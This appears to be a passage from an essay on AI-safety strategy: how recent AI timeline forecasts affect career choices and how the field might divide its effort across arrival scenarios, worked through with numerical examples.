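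Slow work looks even more valuable under Ord's forecast, which leaves a 40% chance that advanced AI arrives between 12 and 100 years from now. If that probability is spread evenly across doublings of the wait, about 4 percentage points fall between 40 and 50 years from now. Finishing the work in 40 years instead of 50 would then lower the risk of extinction by about 4 points, under the FAQ's assumption that the work brings humanity to safety if it finishes first. The whole field would produce this benefit, and one person would contribute only a small part of it. If she moved probability from distant dates to the next few years, her estimate of the benefit would shrink in proportion.

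### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters shortened their timelines in 2026. In April, Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks*, raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The same month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter since April.

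The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the current speedup to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives their range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that they saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

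Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra suggests that AI may now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, which is close to what the company's staff report informally.

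Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

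This milestone is close to the one in Forethought's scenarios, so anyone who accepts the new forecast should greatly raise her credence in the 2027 scenario. But the forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development substantially, so she should first adjust for the chance that someone does. If she puts 60% on a superhuman researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and 25% on a slowdown that would rule it out, her credence should be 75% of 60%, or 45%.

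There are reasons to update less than these forecasters did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main argument. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The model that Lifland and colleagues used in August gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. They have only preliminary explanations for why it was wrong, so the new forecasts call for caution too.

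METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR rates models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. On its original set of tasks, that length doubled every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company can't replace all its researchers with AI until AI can exercise that kind of judgment.

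*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark predict that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as those it completes at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it completes at Google. This gap weakens the inference from benchmark trends to full automation within a year. It doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI could double the pace of research by doing many short tasks quickly.

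The evidence supports a considerably higher credence in early arrival than Ord's 20% within five years, but not certainty about 2027. Before METR's report, Greenblatt had already put 50% on full automation of AI research within five years. Ord's threshold for transformative AI is different and could be reached later. An author who raises her credence in reaching Ord's threshold within five years from 20% to 50% would need her book to do four units of good instead of 1.75.

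### Whether early scenarios are still neglected

A higher credence in early arrival raises its planning weight only if leverage there doesn't fall by as much. Much of that leverage comes from neglect, a word people use in two senses. Greenblatt argues that little total work will have been done if AI arrives soon, and new recruits can't do much to change this within a year. Neglect can also mean that few of today's researchers are planning for early arrival. A researcher needs to know whether that is true too, because if most of them already are, the best early projects may be taken.

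Ord thinks the people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it, though he isn't sure because it is hard to see what everyone is doing. He thinks governments, academics and civil society still do far too little. One reader disagreed about the specialists, saying that in their experience hardly any research on problems other than alignment explains how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Both could be right if many people in technical alignment are working on early scenarios and almost no one in other fields is.

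*Different strategies in AI safety pay off on different timescales* suggests measuring how the safety community divides its effort among timelines. This measurement would be more useful now, because the November forecasts give people a reason to change which timeline they work on. If the amount of work aimed at 2027 doubles, and each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the next person's leverage there is roughly halved. That would cancel the effect of doubling her credence in that timeline.

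Leverage also falls as time passes. When Forethought published its note, the end of 2027 was 23 months away, and by early December 2026 it was less than 13. If a person's leverage is proportional to the months she can work before then, someone who can start at once has lost a little over 40% of it. If her credence in the 2027 scenario has doubled since January, her credence times her leverage has still risen by 13%. Someone who needs six months to prepare had 17 useful months in January and has only 7 now. For her, the same doubling of credence leaves the product 18% lower, so she should give the 2027 scenario less weight than in January, unless her leverage at later dates has fallen too.

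## Turning weights into a career choice and a shared allocation of effort

Someone choosing between a job and a degree is trading her next few years against later ones, so the choice depends on how much weight she gives each period. Trevor Levin works through a choice like this in Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, which appeared in June 2026. (Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety work.)

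### A job now or a master's degree first

The person in Levin's example wants to work on AI policy. She can take an entry-level job in January 2027, or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy and start work in January 2029. The degree would make her 40% more effective every year until the end of 2036, when the rest of her résumé would start to matter more. Otherwise, she achieves the same amount each year.

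If she plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the two options tie. She would have seven years of work without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness with it, which is equivalent to seven.

Levin thinks she should instead ask when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. They have probably made some already, and they will make others after AI passes any given milestone. He therefore spreads "decision importance" over several periods. In a conversation with him, Greenblatt endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% after that. These dates are later than the ones Greenblatt gives for the technology itself.

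Levin uses these shares in place of credences. He multiplies the first by 3 because he expects a person's work to matter more if the crucial period comes early, leaves the next two unchanged, and divides the last by 3. He then rescales the products (0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.13) to sum to one, which gives planning weights of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. He calls this a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance adjusted for leverage".

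The table compares the degree with the job. One unit is what she would achieve by working at her entry-level rate through all four periods.

| Period | Share of importance | Planning weight | Change in her work | Effect by share | Effect by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | Loses all of it | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 40% more effective | +0.10 | +0.10 |
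| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 40% more effective | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | +0.03 | −0.26 |

With the unadjusted shares, the degree gains 0.18 and loses 0.15, so it is slightly better than the job. With the adjusted weights, it gains about 0.17 and loses 0.44, so she should take the job.

### How much depends on the multipliers

Levin took his multipliers from the median answers to Coefficient Giving's 2024 survey of its staff. The survey asked a slightly different question, and he calls this reuse crude. He writes that the numbers are "quite possibly" totally wrong, but he finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones.

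If the other periods keep their values, the degree gains 0.18 and loses 0.15 times the early multiplier, so the degree and the job tie when that multiplier is 1.2. Any larger multiplier favors the job, even one well below 3. The next table shows how the tie point moves when one of the other assumptions changes.

| Change to the example | Early multiplier at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
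| A fifth of the early decisions come before January 2027 | 1.5 |
| The degree's benefit continues after 2036 | 1.6 |
| She does half her usual work while studying | 2.4 |
| The degree makes her 100% more effective, not 40% | 3.0 |
| The early share is 25%, and the others shrink in proportion | 0.6 |

With Levin's multiplier of 3, the options tie if the degree doubles her effectiveness, and the job is better in every other case. Someone who thinks 1.5 is more realistic would find that most of these cases are close or favor the degree.

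The last row matters because Levin wrote before the forecasts of November 2026. If the early share rises from 15% to 17.5%, the job does as much good as the degree even without a multiplier. People who have moved a lot of credence to 2027 could easily have passed that point, although important decisions may come some time after the technology arrives.

She could also work until the end of 2028 and study in 2029 and 2030. If importance is spread evenly within each period and the degree still helps only until 2036, studying later loses 0.125 and gains 0.4 × (0.125 + 0.20) = 0.13 compared with never studying, which is almost a tie. Postponing the degree is worse than studying now by only 0.025 on the unadjusted shares, and better by about 0.27 on the adjusted weights. She can take the job without being sure of the multiplier and decide about the degree after two more years of evidence.

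Levin makes a similar point in a footnote. If the crucial decisions come in the 2030s, a master's degree will still be useful whatever the situation is then, but research aimed at that period is a riskier investment because late scenarios are so hard to predict. He doesn't conclude that nobody should get a master's degree, though he will probably not return to his own after a four-year leave of absence.

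### Weights as a budget for the whole field

Even if this person should take the job, it doesn't follow that everyone in AI safety should concentrate on the years before 2029. The best division of effort depends on how quickly the benefit of each additional person falls as more people work on a scenario.

With constant returns, twice as many people achieve twice as much. Moving someone to the highest-weight scenario then always helps, however many people already work on it, so the whole field should work on that scenario.

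With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. If w is a scenario's weight and x is its share of the field's effort, the total benefit is the sum of w × log x over all the scenarios, plus a constant. A little more effort in one scenario adds benefit at a rate of w/x, so the field gains by moving effort from scenarios where this ratio is low to scenarios where it is high. The total benefit is greatest when the ratio is the same everywhere. Since the weights and the shares both sum to one, the ratio must then be 1, so each scenario's share of effort equals its weight.

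If returns follow a square root instead, doubling the effort multiplies the benefit by about 1.4, and the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. With Levin's weights, the three assumptions give these budgets:

| Returns | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Square root | 63% | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

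In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that logarithmic returns are a good first approximation for any field with many different problems. Logarithmic returns imply that a field's results grow linearly when its resources grow exponentially. Drug research roughly fits this pattern, since spending has risen exponentially while the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown about linearly. He had argued earlier that the expected benefit of working on a single problem of unknown difficulty is often logarithmic too. For example, if alignment is as likely to need between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 2,000 and 4,000, or between 4,000 and 8,000, each of these doublings adds the same chance of success.

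He expects the approximation to fail early in a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. He also cites research by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors and found logarithmic behavior in mature fields but square-root behavior in new ones. Alignment is a young field, so the right budget may be more concentrated than the weights. Nobody has measured its returns, because there is no agreed way to count progress.

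### Which leverage belongs in the budget

A field that uses planning weights as a budget has to avoid counting neglect twice. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, and doubling the effort would do as much good in one as in the other. If 20 people work on the first and 80 on the second, one more person would do four times as much good in the first. Weights based on what one more person can do would therefore be 80% and 20%. The right split is 50 people each, but a field that used these weights as its budget would put 80 people on the first scenario and 20 on the second, which is as lopsided as before.

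To avoid this mistake, the field should base its weights on what a 10% increase in effort would achieve in each scenario, not on what one more person would. Levin's multipliers partly reflect how neglected each scenario is, so 44% may be too large a share of effort to budget for the years before 2029. If removing the effect of neglect lowered the early multiplier to 1.5 and left the others unchanged, the early share would be 28%.

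However, the field also has to consider the work people will do later. Suppose it has 1,000 people from 2027 to 2036, or 10,000 researcher-years. Giving 28% of these to the early period would take 2,800, but only 2,000 are available before 2029. People can keep preparing for the 2030s after 2028, when it will be too late to do more for the early period. This is a reason for most people to work on the early period now, apart from those whose projects take many years or grow over time.

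Moderate errors in the budget do limited damage if returns are logarithmic. If Levin's weights are right but the field divides its effort equally among the four periods, it would do as much good as an ideally divided field with 9% fewer people. If the multipliers should all have been 1 but the field followed Levin's weights, the loss would be equivalent to 26% of its people. That is serious, but much smaller than the loss from giving a period almost no effort. The formula exaggerates this larger loss by making it infinite as effort approaches zero, but a field that puts everyone on one scenario is still relying on constant returns.

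### One person and the gap

A newcomer can do more good by working where the current allocation falls furthest short of the ideal one than by copying the field's budget in her own working week. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* makes this argument for donors. In one of its examples, Bob wants the effective altruism community to spend 30% of its money on global health and 70% on the long-term future. A 2023 estimate put the actual shares at about 70% and 16%. On this argument, Bob should give everything to long-term causes, because splitting his own donation 30/70 would add money to an area that already has more than he wants.

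If returns are logarithmic, she can measure the gap by dividing each scenario's ideal share by its current one. Suppose Levin's weights are the ideal, and the field now divides its effort 60%, 20%, 12% and 8% across the four periods. The ratios are about 0.7 for the years before 2029, 1.2 for 2029 to 2032, and 1.6 for each of the two later periods. The early period has by far the largest weight, but one more person would do more than twice as much good by preparing for 2033 or later than by preparing for the years before 2029.

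Levin isn't sure that the field's actual division of effort differs much from the one his weights imply. If it doesn't, the ratios are all near 1, and a newcomer can choose mostly by what she is good at.

### What the available figures cover

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of AI safety work by timeline or alignment difficulty. The available figures divide it by type of work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025 and non-technical work had 500. The author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Technical work therefore doubled while non-technical work grew fivefold, which raised the non-technical share of the total from 25% to 45%.

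Someone can still use these numbers if she knows which kind of work she expects to matter in each world. Suppose she thinks the ideal budget is 40% technical research, for worlds where alignment is difficult but solvable, and 60% policy, for worlds where only a long delay would help. If we simplify by counting all non-technical work as policy, the ratios are 0.73 for technical research and 1.32 for policy. One more person in policy would then do 1.8 times as much good as one more in technical research, even though the policy side of the field has grown faster.

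Grant totals can be a misleading guide to which research areas are neglected. *A genealogy of AI safety* adds up grants from 2005 to June 2026 and assigns about $764 million to particular projects. About 43% of that went to building the field, through fellowships and large government programs, for example. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received only about $1 million, but the number of interpretability papers a year rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. A newcomer who looked only at grants would think interpretability was badly neglected, even though the number of papers suggests it is crowded. AI companies pay for some of this research themselves, and that money doesn't appear as grants.

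A reader of Oscar Delaney's essay on timelines proposed a table with kinds of work as rows, arrival dates as columns, and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. If someone also estimated how many people were working on each combination, newcomers could see the gaps. Even rough categories such as high, medium and low would help, because newcomers now mostly have to judge from the people they happen to know.

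### When many people follow the same argument

A gap can close while people are still moving to fill it. Suppose 300 of the field's 1,000 people work on early scenarios and the ideal number is 440. Each of the other 700 calculates that she would do about 1.8 times as much good by switching. If they all switch, nobody is left on later scenarios. Only 140 of them, or one in five, need to switch to reach the ideal number.

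If they couldn't communicate, they could each switch with 20% probability, like the researchers who randomize before publishing a risky paper. In practice, they can do better by announcing their plans, or by switching a few at a time and counting again. The people who would lose least by leaving their present work should switch first.

Crowding also affects the choice between the job and the degree. If returns are logarithmic and later effort stays the same, effort on the early period would have to grow 2.5-fold to bring Levin's multiplier down from 3 to 1.2. The whole field took about three years to grow 2.75-fold, from 400 people to 1,100. New recruits alone are therefore unlikely to make the degree the better choice before the end of 2028, but people already in the field could do so by switching to work on the early period.

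Levin had earlier doubted that neglect was a useful guide. In a March 2025 post in *tlevin's Quick takes*, he suggested looking directly at existing projects and asking whether one could improve them, do easy work they had missed, or make other people more effective. He added that if other people are already doing the work, that is weak evidence that it can succeed. Michael Dickens replied that he still considered neglect a strong heuristic.

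Their disagreement is partly about what to measure. A newcomer wants to know how much one more person would add, and headcount is a proxy for that. If she can see that a team of 50 lacks someone with her skills, she should give that gap more weight than the team's size. Headcount is more useful for choosing between whole areas she doesn't know well, because she can't easily tell which gaps are real.

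### Personal fit within a shared plan

Two people with the same credences about when AI will arrive may still have good reasons to plan for different dates. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney recommends that people in leading AI companies and key government posts focus on very early arrival, and that high-school students focus on later arrival. He tentatively suggests that the community as a whole focus on about the 30th percentile of its timelines, the date by which it thinks AI is 30% likely to have arrived.

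Levin's example assumes that the policy worker would be fully effective from her first day. If she needed most of 2027 and 2028 to learn the job, she would give up less by studying. With Levin's multiplier, the degree and the job are equally good if she would achieve 40% as much in those two years as a fully effective worker. If she would achieve less than that, the degree is better, unless the job would teach her as much as the degree.

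Her choice also depends on who else could do the work. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* criticizes "single-player" thinking, in which a person looks for her best option assuming that nobody else will respond. That assumption works for a donor whose gifts don't affect what others give, but it can fail in a community where people share aims and adjust to one another. In such a community, 80,000 Hours recommends considering how best to allocate everyone across the available roles.

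Suppose two researchers could fill two openings, one on an urgent project and one on a slow project. These are the units of good each would do, after weighting by scenario:

| | Urgent project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 100 | 65 |
| Second researcher | 90 | 60 |

The second researcher has applied for the urgent project, and nobody has applied for the slow one. If the first researcher treats that as fixed, she will expect to add 10 units on the urgent project and 65 on the slow one, so she will choose the slow one. But if she takes the urgent project, the second researcher will take the slow one, and together they will do 160 units of good, compared with 155 if she takes the slow one.

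The usual definition of counterfactual impact still gives the right answer if she includes what the other researcher would do next. Her mistake was to assume that he would do nothing. In a real job market she may not know his alternatives, and he may leave the field if he doesn't get the job, in which case her first calculation was correct.

### Plans that get in one another's way

Dividing people among scenarios works best when their projects don't interfere. The commenter who imagined a hundred people playing to separate outs doubted this would hold. Another comment on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* adds that plans built on false assumptions do more harm when different people commit to different plans.

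Suppose five groups each have a plan with a 2% chance of averting catastrophe, and no two of the plans could work in the same world. If the groups don't affect one another, their combined chance is 10%. If each plan reduces the chance of every other plan by a tenth, the combined chance falls to 6.6%. If each reduces it by a third, the combined chance falls to about 2%, no better than one group alone, even though each group could still honestly report that its plan was one of humanity's few outs.

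Campaigning for a pause and helping a careful company extend its lead could conflict in this way. Other combinations do little harm. Tests that reveal whether a model is deceiving its developers could help a company, a regulator or the inspectors enforcing a treaty. When people can't agree on one plan, they have a reason to prefer work that many plans could use, even if it isn't the best choice for any single plan.

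A commenter on Ladish's post drew a similar lesson from programming. He was most optimistic about plans that resembled tidying a codebase when nobody knows where the bugs are, as opposed to playing for a particular card. In a field of many small groups, tidying also helps because one group's improvements rarely undo another's.

80,000 Hours also recommends being honest, being helpful and investing in ways to share information. Most of the benefit of these habits goes to others, so they look unimportant in a calculation for one person. In the example with five groups, lowering interference from a third to a tenth would more than triple the combined chance of success, which no single group could do by improving its own plan.

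### Exploring worlds that look hopeless

A budget based on current estimates gives little or nothing to worlds where nobody sees a way to help. Some of those estimates are wrong, and the field will find out only if somebody keeps looking for ways to help in those worlds.

Suppose the researcher with the one-year grant, whose usual work is worth 15 chances in a million a year, had ten years of funding instead. She could spend the first year looking for an approach that would work in the hopeless world, which has a credence of 0.35. If she found one with the same leverage of 1 in 10,000 there, each remaining year would be worth 35 in a million, 20 more than her usual work. Over nine years she would gain 180 in a million, compared with the 15 she gave up in the first year. Exploring is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 1-in-12 chance of success.

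That threshold is high for a world she considers hopeless. But if she published her findings and 100 researchers in her position switched to the new approach as a result, the threshold would fall to 1 in 1,200, or to 1 in 120 if crowding took away nine tenths of the gain. Exploration can therefore be a good use of the field's money even when it would be a poor choice for someone working alone.

The case also depends on how much time is left. If she has only two years to use her discovery, the threshold for her alone rises from 1 in 12 to 3 in 8. For the 100 researchers, it is still only 3 in 800 without crowding. A funder who expects early arrival might reasonably pay a few people to do this while advising most researchers to continue with work they already know how to do.

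Those few people could start by listing the assumptions that make a world look hopeless and testing the ones that are easiest to check. If Cotton-Barratt is right that returns are often higher at the start of a field, the first researcher to examine such a world seriously may learn more than the hundredth person on a popular project. But if she checks the main assumptions and they all hold up, she should lower her estimate of how much she would learn by exploring further, and return to her other work.
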